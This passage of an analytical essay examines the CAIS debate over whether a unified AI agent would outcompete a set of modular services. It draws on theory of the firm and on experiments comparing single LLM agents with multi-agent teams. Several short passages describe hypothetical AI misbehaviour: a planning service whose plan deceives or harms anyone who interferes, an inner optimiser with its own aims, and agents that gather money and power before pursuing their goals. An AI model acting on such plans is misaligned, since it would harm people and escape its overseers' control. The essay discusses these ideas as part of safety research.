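The proof compares the best possible systems and ignores their cost. Gwern conceded that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train, though he expected their advantage in final performance to grow with better hardware and harder problems. A customer with a limited budget may still get more from the tool. Drexler's argument about racing cars and buses concerns this kind of cost.

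### Integrated systems at a single task

In his summary of Drexler's report, Shah wrote that deep learning seemed to show that end-to-end training beats structured approaches, such as dividing work among separate services, wherever developers can use it. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be following. He expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computation. He then expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once developers could make one.

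After corresponding with Drexler, Shah stopped framing the disagreement around a "monolithic" agent and made a more careful claim. For any particular task, given enough computation, data and model size, he expected an opaque, well-integrated system to outperform a transparent, modular set of services. He limited this claim to performance at the task, and granted that the modular services would generalise better to situations unlike their training, making them more robust and flexible.

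Besides the record of end-to-end training, Shah drew on observations about people. Academics who work in several fields carry ideas and intuitions from one to another, and sometimes make large contributions that more experienced specialists could not. Psychologists have put enormous effort into turning knowledge of human behaviour into explicit theories, yet people's intuitive understanding of each other is still far better. Shah suspected that people solve large problems in a structured way because human brains are too small, and take in too little data, to benefit from doing otherwise.

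The comparison with psychology is weaker than it looks because it contrasts a written theory with a brain, whereas Drexler's services can be opaque neural networks that exchange vectors. The example of academics is better evidence because it suggests that knowledge of one subject improves work in another in ways that a narrow interface might block. Drexler replies that direct links between most subjects are sparse, but a few could still be valuable.

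Shah's claim is also about one task at a time. A developer could accept it and still build a thousand separate systems, each opaque, well integrated and trained for one job. These would be services by Drexler's definition, and Drexler had already accepted end-to-end training within a task. The claim supports technical integration inside each service, but it supports a unified agent only if the "task" is as broad as running a company.

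Shah's concession about generalisation also matters commercially, because a company whose customers often make unfamiliar requests might prefer the structured system even if it scores lower on familiar ones. Shah treated goals as a separate question. He thought it reasonable to predict that well-integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans, but he still worried that training might produce an optimiser with its own aims inside the system.

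### Tasks that do not come apart

Ngo tried to show why integration would spread beyond a single task. He first argued that many complex tasks don't split easily into parts, using the writing of his comments on CAIS as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote. He had formed it through conversations and reading, it kept changing during the writing, and it drew on much of what he knew about other things. He could not see how to divide the work of understanding a high-level idea among several services, or how a single service for understanding it would pass the result to an essay-writing service.

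In his second step, Ngo allowed that an advanced system might well have modules, but he objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, each module's role and its connections to the others. He thought this would be very uncompetitive, because people aren't clever enough to know how the best cognitive structures work. Like Shah, he cited the success of end-to-end training. But CAIS needs each service to perform a known task. Without that requirement, Ngo pointed out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as unsafe as any other agent.

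Drexler expected deep learning to remain opaque and proposed controlling the information and resources that cross each service's boundary, which does not require people to understand everything inside the service. Ngo's objection therefore applies mainly to the boundaries, and it is stronger the more performance developers lose by keeping them in places that people can recognise.

Third, people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, unifying them would probably be more efficient. Suppose each of twenty services needs a general understanding of language that costs $50 million to train, plus $1 million of training for its own job. Building them separately costs $1.02 billion, while training the shared part once reduces the total to $70 million.

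This is a strong argument for sharing the expensive part, but there are several ways to share it. Twenty companies could rent the same language model and each add their own training, which would save the same money without common ownership or giving their products a common goal. Drexler similarly described reusing a component in many settings as a way to transfer what it has learned.

Ngo thought another benefit of unification was that an entity that picks up new tasks as quickly as people do would not need retraining for each one. Nick Bostrom had similarly argued in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that writing special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy would take so long that some of the jobs would change before the programmers finished. Drexler's answer is the development service, which builds new systems as they are needed. Whether this is better than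 a single agent that learns quickly presumably depends on how often new tasks appear and how long it takes to build a service. If a worker faces an unfamiliar problem every few minutes, ordering a new system each time seems hopeless unless the development service is extremely fast.

The point about the redundant chief executive completes Ngo's case. He summarized his objections as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A spelling checker is easy to make safe, but a hundred services like it will not produce a good essay on AI safety. A service that can write the essay by itself needs a broad understanding of the subject and its readers, which makes it harder to be sure what else it might do.

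Drexler would deny that broad knowledge makes a service unsafe, and he meant his translator example to show that it doesn't. Even if Ngo is right about both halves of the dilemma, some services of intermediate power may be safe enough and also combine well enough. Ngo's argument suggests that this range is narrow but doesn't show that it is empty, and it could differ between industries.

Ngo found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he thought unified agents would eventually overtake the services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. Drexler sees no such advantage because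 he expects development services to supply the improvements.

### Where a lasting goal would come from

An autonomous, well-integrated system could still finish its job and stop. The classic worries that a system would gather resources and resist shutdown apply only if its goal extends well beyond the job. In the discussion of his summary of Drexler's report, Shah said that all existing techniques produced systems that optimise over a bounded period, and that it was unclear how developers would use them to build anything else.

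The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that a bounded planning service might be enough to cause harm. Someone could ask it for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan might involve deceiving or harming anyone who could interfere. Normally a person would read the plan and reject it. But a developer in a hurry could remove the part of the service that makes plans readable and have machines carry them out directly. Shah answered that the dangerous aims would then belong to the plan and not to the service. That seemed to him like an easier problem, though he couldn't say exactly why. Karnofsky's separation between calculating and acting offers little protection here, because a developer can easily undo it.

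Companies can also profit from making a narrow system optimise for longer-term results. Gwern described how YouTube moved from predicting the next video a user would watch to a reinforcement learning method that accounted for the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said that it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar content. The system still only recommended videos, but its new objective rewarded changing users' behaviour over time.

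Kokotajlo went further and argued that the best way to achieve almost any sufficiently hard goal is to put it aside, gather knowledge, money and power, use them to gather more, and return to the goal once you have enough. He compared the goal to cargo that sits in a compartment while the rest of the vehicle moves it. He also expected some training processes to produce agents that work this way even if their designers didn't intend it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, later made a similar claim about language models and added that AI companies were deliberately building agents because their users wanted them.

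Of these arguments, Kokotajlo's comes closest to predicting a unified agent with lasting aims, but it is also the most speculative. He called his theory a "beta version" and said he had nothing like a proof or a decisive empirical study. His argument also assumes that the agent has time to gather resources and permission to keep them. An AI system with a fixed budget and a short deadline would usually do better to start on its task than to gather resources first.

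Some customers will want agents that work without a deadline. A reader of Drexler's 2023 review argued that even if services could do everything the productive economy needs, an individual might still want an agent that earns money for them indefinitely, with little or no supervision. Drexler had acknowledged the possibility of such "money-maximizers" in 2019 and said that they posed particularly difficult problems.

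## The case that cheap coordination produces one decision-maker

Gwern and Ngo expected unified agents to outcompete modular services because they would do better work. The cryptographer Wei Dai has a separate reason to expect integration, drawn from the theory of the firm. It could hold even if an integrated system were no better than a set of services at any particular task.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, pointed out that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge, and that both options have overheads. Trading has transaction costs, and the companies miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. Merging avoids some of this but adds agency costs for as long as the company exists, because managers and employees have aims of their own and someone has to monitor them.

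Dai thought two AI systems might escape them. He supposed that each has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the system wants it. The two systems could build a third that maximises a weighted average,

*U* = *wU<sub>A</sub>* + (1 − *w*)*U<sub>B</sub>*

and hand over all their information and assets. They would have to check the new system only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a "singleton", a single decision-maker.

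That would be fully unified agency, but it requires the systems to have utility functions they can find and combine. A neural network may not contain a utility function that anyone can read out, and the two sides would still have to agree on *w*. Readers raised both problems when Dai returned to the subject. He replied that the systems might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and that systems able to do this would outcompete the rest. His reply is a guess about how future networks will be organised.

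Dai's later version of the argument does not use utility functions. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) imagined a company whose workers are all artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs that can do roughly any mental work a person can. These workers all try to do what the chief executive wants.

### Why companies stop growing

Large companies have an advantage because they can spread the cost of a factory or a piece of software over more customers, and because some products become more useful as more people use them. Dai argues that companies nevertheless stop growing because coordination costs among people rise faster than the number of people.

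A simple model shows how this limits size. Suppose a company has a fixed cost *F* and *n* workers, and every pair of workers costs it *c* in monitoring, misunderstandings and office politics. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the cost per worker is

*F*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term falls as the company grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when *n* is √(2*F*/*c*). If *F* is $5 million and *c* is $1,000, the best size is 100 workers.

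Dai thought most of these costs come from people wanting different things. Employees shirk, so managers monitor them. Departments fight over budgets, and people put effort into looking useful. If all workers want what the chief executive wants, these costs largely disappear, and companies can grow much bigger. On efficiency grounds alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

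In the model, however, the best size is inversely proportional to the square root of *c*. Cutting *c* by 99%, from $1,000 to $10 per pair, raises the best size from 100 workers to 1,000. The company grows without limit only if *c* falls to zero. Real companies do not need every worker to deal with every other, so their coordination costs may rise more slowly with size than the model assumes. Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* reviewed the evidence and concluded that large firms suffer significant disadvantages, but that nobody had quantified them coherently. Dai's premise is therefore plausible, but we cannot infer from it how large an AI-run company would become.

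### What merging monopolies gain

A less familiar advantage of size on Dai's list is that monopolies in different industries can supply each other at the cost of production once they merge.

Suppose one company is the only maker of a motor, which costs $2 to produce. Another is the only company that can turn the motor into a toy, which it does at no further cost. The price at which it can sell *Q* toys is

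*P* = 10 − *Q*

If the motor company charges *w* for each motor, the toy company makes the most profit by selling (10 − *w*)/2 toys. The motor company knows this and so chooses *w* to maximise its own profit,

(*w* − 2)(10 − *w*)/2

which is highest when *w* is $6. The toy company then buys two motors and sells two toys at $8 each. The motor company earns $8 and the toy company $4, for a joint profit of $12.

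After a merger, the toy division can have motors for $2. It sells four toys at $6 and the company earns $16. The customers gain too, if we measure their gain by how much more they would have been willing to pay:

| Arrangement | Toy price | Toys sold | Joint profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolies | $8 | 2 | $12 | $2 |
| One merged monopoly | $6 | 4 | $16 | $8 |
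| Toys sold at cost | $2 | 8 | $0 | $32 |

The merged company still overcharges the public, so the total gain is $24 out of a possible $32. Dai thought the remaining waste would also disappear if a single AGI controlled the whole economy, since no separate seller would be trying to profit from the buyer.

The example only works if both companies are monopolies. If several companies made the motor, competition would push its price down towards $2 without a merger. Even two monopolies could do as well as a merged company by signing a contract. The motor company could sell motors at $2 each plus a fixed fee of $10, which would leave it with $10 instead of $8 and the toy company with $6 instead of $4. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, observes that this kind of reasoning seems to prove that mergers are never worthwhile, because two firms could always sign a contract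 to behave as if they had merged.

In practice, the companies will find it hard to agree on the fee if the motor company exaggerates its costs or the toy company hides how well its toys sell. So the gain from merging depends on contracts being expensive to negotiate and check. If AI systems could do both cheaply, the two companies might collect the extra $4 without merging.

### What aligned workers still have to tell each other

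Rohin Shah found Dai's argument "quite compelling" for human-level systems that developers can align with one person, but he thought some costs would remain because different workers know different things.

Dai answered that economists' usual problem with private information comes from conflicting aims. A monopolist who knew exactly what each customer would pay could charge each of them a penny less, and every worthwhile sale would go ahead. Customers will not reveal this amount, because the monopolist would use it against them. Copies of one AGI have no such reason to hide information, so they can ask each other for it.

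Shah had a different obstacle to coordination in mind. When he worked in large companies, the company's plan, to the extent that it had one, was too large and complicated for him to understand easily, though he did not feel at odds with the company's aims. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might be less efficient than letting people work with a partial picture, even if they all wanted the plan to succeed.

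Economists recognise both kinds of cost. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, describe one line of research on motivating people whose objectives differ, and a less developed one on coordinating people who can take in only limited information. Dai's argument mostly addresses the first. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives an example of the second. A car dealership's marketing staff advertise particular cars, but when customers call, the salespeople don't know which ones. Nobody is hiding the information, but the two groups rarely talk, and the salespeople would need it in a different format anyway. AI workers could presumably fix this more easily than people can, but someone would still have to work out which workers need which information.

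A company that owns everything may face a harder version of this problem. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers to explain the limits of firms with Ludwig von Mises's argument about economic calculation. Mises held that a planner who owns all the means of production has no market prices for them, and so cannot tell which use is worth most. The merged toy company knows that a motor costs $2 because it buys copper and labour from outsiders. If it also owned the copper mines and every other business that used copper, it would have to work out copper's value itself. A very capable AI might manage this, but honest workers alone would not be enough.

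Shah also doubted that the argument applied to Drexler's services. If developers optimise each service for its own task, the services may work against each other. One that finds potential customers might pass on hundreds of people with no real prospect of buying, because its score depends on the number it finds. Dai agreed, and saw this as another reason to expect competition to push developers from services towards AGI. He added that a self-improving agent would improve faster than a self-improving collection of services with the same resources, because its parts would not conflict during the research. Shah replied that this did not address what he considered the main argument for services, that they are technically easier to build.

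Dai's conclusion depends on how the services are trained. A developer could score the customer-finding service on completed sales, or use copies of one model for several services and instruct them all to serve the same client. Either change would remove much of the conflict while keeping the services bounded. The harm from conflict is therefore a reason to give services compatible objectives, which is a weaker requirement than replacing them with one agent.

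### Hanson's divisions

Dai answered Shah's point about complicated plans with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, Hanson compared a dozen independent firms with one firm that has a dozen divisions. Each division keeps the same accounts as an independent firm would and pays its manager on the same measures of performance. Investors can buy shares linked to a single division. The chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and otherwise leaves them alone.

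For most purposes, such a company would have no overall plan, so workers wouldn't need to understand one. Dai thought that a company of aligned AGIs could adopt this arrangement and also gain from better coordination, including cheaper internal pricing. If so, a single AGI could still be the most efficient way to run everything, despite ordinary communication costs.

Shah pointed out that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms. They would survive or fail as a group, and the company would no longer see which businesses do well. Dai replied that separate accounts would still show which divisions were losing money. Shah accepted this, but said he had imagined each division becoming a monopoly in its field, leaving the company nothing to replace a bad division with. He guessed that the effect was small and became more convinced that conflicting aims were the larger problem.

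Dai still had some doubt. Hanson had told him that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly, and Dai had never found a list of the other factors Hanson had in mind.

Hanson originally asked why large companies don't already work this way. He suggested that either divisions can't really reproduce the accounts, investors and incentives of separate firms, or they could but chief executives won't let them. He found the second explanation more plausible, since a chief executive who leaves the divisions alone has little to do and may deserve less pay than the people running them.

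Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib (2009), suggested that chief executives overrate their own judgement and that large firms are partly a contest for status. But he also argued that a division should not always behave like an independent firm. The Financial Products unit of the insurer AIG could sell huge amounts of risky credit insurance because it relied on its parent's top credit rating. A separate company without that rating would never have got started. More central control might have prevented the disaster.

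### Why promises not to interfere fail

Williamson had posed much the same puzzle about mergers. Suppose a bakery buys the mill that supplies its flour, lets the mill's manager carry on as before, and intervenes only when doing so will make more money for the two businesses together. The combined company should never do worse than two separate ones, and should sometimes do better. If so, it should also buy the farm, the shops and eventually everything else. Williamson called the bakery's policy selective intervention and argued that it is impossible to carry out.

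The policy depends on four promises. The bakery promises that the mill will keep its profits, so that the manager has as much reason to work hard as before. The manager promises to look after machines that now belong to the bakery. The bakery also promises to interfere only when it expects a net gain, and to report the gains honestly and share them as agreed.

None of these promises is self-enforcing. The bakery controls the accounts, so it can lower the price it pays for flour or charge the mill more for the wear on its machines. If the manager neglects the machines, the bakery may not find out for years and will struggle to prove it. The bakery can also claim that an intervention was necessary when it was only convenient. To prevent this, the two sides would need an arbiter who charged nothing and knew everything they knew. A manager who expects these problems will put in less effort, so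 the bakery will probably end up paying the manager a salary and supervising the work.

Crémer reviewed the formal models that economists have built to explain the puzzle, including Grossman and Hart's, and found that in all of them the owner can still act after signing the contract and cannot commit in advance to acting as a separate firm would. For instance, a company might promise to ignore employees who lobby their superiors for favourable decisions, but once those employees have produced useful information, the company will want to act on it.

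An owner's good intentions are not enough to solve this. In a model Crémer published in 1995, a manager works hard partly because a good result will show that they are able. An owner with inside information can recognise an able manager even after a bad result, which is kinder to the manager but removes some of the reason to work hard. An outside customer sees only the results, and so gives the manager a stronger incentive.

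Nicolai Foss, who studies organisations, thinks economists sometimes overstate the contrast between firms and markets. In *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (2006), he notes that courts do not enforce every promise between separate firms either. Where the legal system is weak, people may keep promises better inside a firm, so one would expect more mergers.

There is also some evidence that frequent intervention can help. *More on Selective Intervention* describes a study by Foss and three colleagues of 528 units within a European financial company. The units belonged to 48 functions, such as IT and human resources, in 13 countries. Units carried out their function's strategy better where people in that function saw headquarters as intervening often, perhaps because this made priorities clear. But the study used surveys to measure how well units followed a strategy from above,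 and it did not compare them with independent firms. Intervention might therefore help a company carry out its plans without preserving the incentives that Williamson thought it would lose.

### What changes if the workers are AI systems

Dai's AI workers would make most of the bakery's promises unnecessary, though they would do little to make them more credible. An AI system that already wants what the bakery's owner wants will work hard without a share of the profits and look after the machines without a promise. It has no reason to mind how the owner divides the gains, and it will lobby for a bigger budget only if it thinks the owner would want it to have one. The problem of Crémer's able manager also disappears, because the AI does not work to build a reputation.

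This reasoning holds only if the systems share the owner's aims closely, even when unmonitored. If a developer trains the mill's system to maximise the tonnage of flour, the system may neglect quality or overstate its output, and the bakery will have to monitor it much as it would monitor a person. The AIG case is easier to fix if the division cares about the parent company's survival, but the division still has to know how much risk the others are taking.

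The owner's mistakes also remain. A chief executive who overrates their judgement can give bad orders to AI workers as easily as to people, and the AI workers may carry them out more faithfully. Foss has suggested that a steep hierarchy sometimes protects a company by keeping top managers too far from the work to meddle in it. A company whose chief executive can question every AI worker directly would lose that protection. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that the ability to copy and merge AI workers will matter more than people expect, though he sees only a 25% chance that his description of such firms is roughly correct.

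If all this works, the result is a very large organisation with one decision-maker at the top. In Dai's 2019 version, that decision-maker is a person. The AI systems share an owner and a purpose, but each copy might still do a bounded job and stop. Shah therefore thought the argument was mainly a reason to worry about stable authoritarian governments. He expected existing institutions, especially competition law, to restrain companies.

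Dai thought that countries might put their whole economies under one AGI, perhaps aligned with a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear, since countries do not go bankrupt as companies do. Dai replied that it would fall behind in resources and bargaining power, and that war would increase the pressure. He recalled that many Western intellectuals once favoured central planning because they expected the Soviet economy to do better, and admitted that this was also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

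### Trade so dense that it resembles a merger

Dai's companies grow because an owner takes control of more of the economy. In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that something like a single agent could form even if nobody did this, because trade and merger become hard to tell apart once communication is good enough.

Like Coase writing about the telephone, Millidge started from the point that better communication lowers both transaction costs and internal coordination costs. He thought this was why better communication has not split the economy into tiny firms that buy everything they need. Firms and states have instead grown far larger. He then applied the same reasoning to minds.

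A person needs a wide range of abilities because language is a slow way to draw on other people's. Millidge compared this to a country with a single port that lets out one ship a day. AI systems that could pass skills and knowledge directly to each other would specialise much further. An advanced civilisation would also have stored answers to most of its problems, so few systems would need to work things out from scratch, and general agency of the human kind would become rare in individual minds.

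It would then reappear at a higher level. Millidge compared this to a liver cell, which can't live and reproduce by itself. The cell relies on other cells for nearly everything and functions as just one part of the body. He thought that many specialised firms trading at almost no cost would similarly function as one giant firm, whoever owned them.

The argument assumes that no single system has already taken over. It also assumes that computing power, storage and above all bandwidth have grown enormously, and that minds have no firm boundaries and can absorb parts of each other while keeping some individuality. The argument depends heavily on this last assumption, which grants from the start that exchange between minds is nearly as easy as thought within one.

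Millidge's own account of contracting suggests that bandwidth may not be the main obstacle. He says that most of the cost of outsourcing comes from explaining the context, defining the job and checking the result, rather than from the transaction itself. Original research is hard to contract out because nobody can specify a good result in advance. Faster communication helps the client explain the context, but helps much less with deciding what to ask for.

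Millidge reasons that very low transaction costs would make coordination easy, that the firms' actions would therefore become highly correlated, and that we could then treat the firms as one higher-level agent. The last step is the weakest, because correlated behaviour is poor evidence of a common goal. When a central bank raises interest rates, thousands of lenders raise theirs too, yet each would still take the others' customers if it could. To call the lenders an agent, we would need to find some outcome that their actions jointly serve, and see them adapt to keep serving it when circumstances change. Correlation isn't necessary for agency either, since liver cells and neurons behave very differently within the same animal.

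Cells also differ from trading firms in their incentives. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and most can pass them on only if the body reproduces, whereas a firm that trades cheaply with its neighbours still keeps its own profits. Millidge considered several forces that might keep minds separate, including a desire for autonomy and coalitions against any type that became too common, but he doubted that they would last. He also mentioned a worry that index funds, which hold shares in many competing firms, may weaken those firms' incentive to compete. In that case, the firms' common interest would come from common ownership, which cheap trade does not create.

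## Does one general system outperform a set of specialists?

Drexler and Shah disagreed about integration before any developer had a single model that could do a wide range of tasks reasonably well. Drexler doubted that training very different tasks together would help much, while Shah expected integrated systems to perform better at any given task. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that CAIS had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks with little extra effort.

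Barnett had taken Drexler's report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, though Drexler may not have meant this. This made some sense in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny. It makes much less sense if adequate performance takes around 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, because each new model would have to relearn the same language and general knowledge.

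Ngo had made a similar point about services that need the same faculties, but in Barnett's hypothetical figures, nearly all the cost of automating a task is shared with other tasks. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating a hundred tasks costs $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, automating all hundred costs about $1.1 trillion.

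Services that look separate, such as a bank's fraud checker, a translation website and a coding assistant, can therefore all be adapted copies of one model. Barnett thought this was consistent with CAIS, though it greatly changed what he expected the AI industry to look like.

Services can share much more than they do under ordinary fine-tuning, where improving a translator does nothing for a fraud checker. A reader of Shah's summary of CAIS imagined a language service that supplies a text classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator. Each sends its errors back, and the language service uses them to improve the representation they all share. Shah agreed that there was a spectrum between fully modular and fully end-to-end systems, but worried that the shared representation would become harder for people to interpret as it adapted to the services around it.

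### When a specialist pays for itself

Barnett still expected some specialisation, because general models cost more to run. Once a company has adapted a model to a task, it will want to compress the model as far as it can without making the results worse. He thought translation might need far less computation than running a company, where very general abilities could be worth paying for.

Let *S* be the cost of making a specialist, *g* the cost of using the general model once, and *s* the cost of using the specialist once. The specialist pays for itself after

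*n* = *S*/(*g* − *s*)

uses. If it costs $90,000 to make and cuts the cost of processing an invoice from 1 cent to 0.1 cents, the company breaks even after 10 million invoices.

The company may not have long to recover the money it spent on the specialist. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. After a year at that rate, a general model would process an invoice for 0.08 cents, less than the specialist's cost per invoice when it was new. The company could build another specialist from a newer, cheaper base model. But even if the specialist's running costs had fallen just as fast, it would save only 0.07 cents per invoice, and the company would have to process 130 million invoices to recover another $90,000.

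The price of a given level of performance falls at very different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that it may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 each year, and another that the cost of solving problems from a 2024 mathematics competition fell only about threefold. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. A specialist that matches today's best general models at one job may therefore have to compete fairly soon with an open model running on the customer's own computer.

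Specialists should last longest where the job is stable and the volume enormous. They should give way soonest in the shared core, which few companies can afford to build. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers running models as well as training them, so it isn't the price of one model, but it suggests why most firms adapt another company's.

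### Experiments with teams of copies

These prices don't show whether dividing a job improves the work. Many experiments have compared one AI agent with a team, but in most of them the team members are copies of one model with different instructions. A copy told to act as an accountant knows no more accounting than one told to act as a lawyer, so these experiments don't test specialisation. They do test the drawbacks of splitting a job among systems that have to send each other messages, which Drexler's services would also face.

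*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each working alone and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, the members never communicated and the system collected their answers. The second had an orchestrator, the third let the members debate as equals, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with debate. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same maximum number of steps in total, so each team member got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and set of tasks.

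The table gives the average score of the single agents on five of the six sets of tasks, and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team:

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
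| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, the team without communication gained 1.7% and the team with an orchestrator lost 19.2%. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent could look into news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent went through the sources one at a time and covered fewer of them.

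The Minecraft tasks don't divide in this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in the grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every member could already see it. Only the third member, which did the crafting, had a necessary job. The rest of the team's effort went into messages, which left fewer steps for the task itself.

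Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human overseers, gives a rough idea of how much the order of the work matters. If a fraction *q* of a job has to happen in sequence and *k* agents share the rest equally, then even with free communication

speed-up = 1/(*q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*)

Eight agents finish a job that is 10% sequential almost five times as fast as one agent. If the job is 80% sequential, they finish it only 1.2 times as fast, and a modest amount of messaging between agents would eliminate the gain.

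Kim and colleagues matched the number of steps but not the cost. They estimate that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, and AI companies charge by the token. The gain on financial analysis is large enough that a team may well be worth the money there, but the experiment doesn't show that a team beats a single agent with the same budget.

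They also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The threshold is rough, since the best teams did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, where single agents already scored 63%. The statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. If the threshold holds, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, though people will presumably give those models harder ones.

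### What gets lost between agents

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team makes from *C* and passes between its members. Processing cannot add information about *Y*, so

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a contract can't reveal a clause that it leaves out. An ideal reader of the full contract could also write the summary for itself, and then do whatever the team would have done with it.

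Real models often overlook things in long documents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore predicted that a single agent would outperform a team when it could use its material well, and that teams would catch up as the material became longer or noisier. They tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, and compared a single agent with five designs for teams of copies of the same model. Every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers.

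With only 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, several team designs scored higher on average than single agents. With 500, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best team design, debate, averaged 38.0%. Tran and Kiela concluded that a single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget above the smallest. In at least one apparent exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone on one set of questions with 500 tokens, while two team designs scored 66%. However, they found that Gemini's controls on thinking were unreliable in ways that could make teams look better. The budget also excluded the tokens that agents spent reading each other's messages, so teams generally failed to pull ahead even with this extra allowance.

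If five agents discuss a question, some of their success may also come from having five attempts at it. A fairer test compares the discussion with the most common of five independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, used this comparison to re-examine nine studies, including the two above. In one of them, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the agents' initial answers 74.7%. The vote also took less computation because it skipped the debate.

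Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than rivals that voted across several attempts or had a matched budget, and they tied or lost in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so this isn't a fair sample of all research on teams. Still, 53 of the teams' 123 apparent wins over a single attempt disappeared when the rival could vote across several.

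Debate is expensive because every agent has to read what the others wrote. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and an answer makes up a fraction *r* of the tokens in one independent attempt. For the price of the debate, a developer could buy

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent attempts. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = ½, that comes to 35. The second term grows roughly with the square of the team's size, as the cost of office politics did in the model of Dai's growing company.

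Reading other agents' answers can also make a good agent worse. Suppose that in each round an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. Accuracy then rises only while it is below

*a*/(*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, discussion helps agents that are right less than 75% of the time and harms those that are right more often. The model is crude because it assumes the number of colleagues who agree makes no difference. But it would help explain why Kim and colleagues saw teams lose their value as single agents improved.

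CAIS faces a harder test when each agent has information that the others lack, as separate services often would. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, different parts of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. The evidence that all five received favoured the wrong candidate. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Every copy mentioned all the evidence that it alone held in only 6% of cases. Larger models would probably share more, and services with fixed interfaces can require each part to report its information, but the developer would have to anticipate what the other parts will need.

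Other studies of failed teams found similar problems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. In several of the systems, such as one that simulates a software company, developers assign the agents different roles. About 42% of the failures came from badly specified tasks and roles, 37% from problems between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring each other, and 21% from poor checking. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that most of the problems arose in correcting mistakes and reaching agreement. Many failures began just after the agents first saw each other's answers. Neither study ran a single agent on the same budget, so they explain how teams fail but don't show that one agent would have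 succeeded.

### Where teams earn their cost

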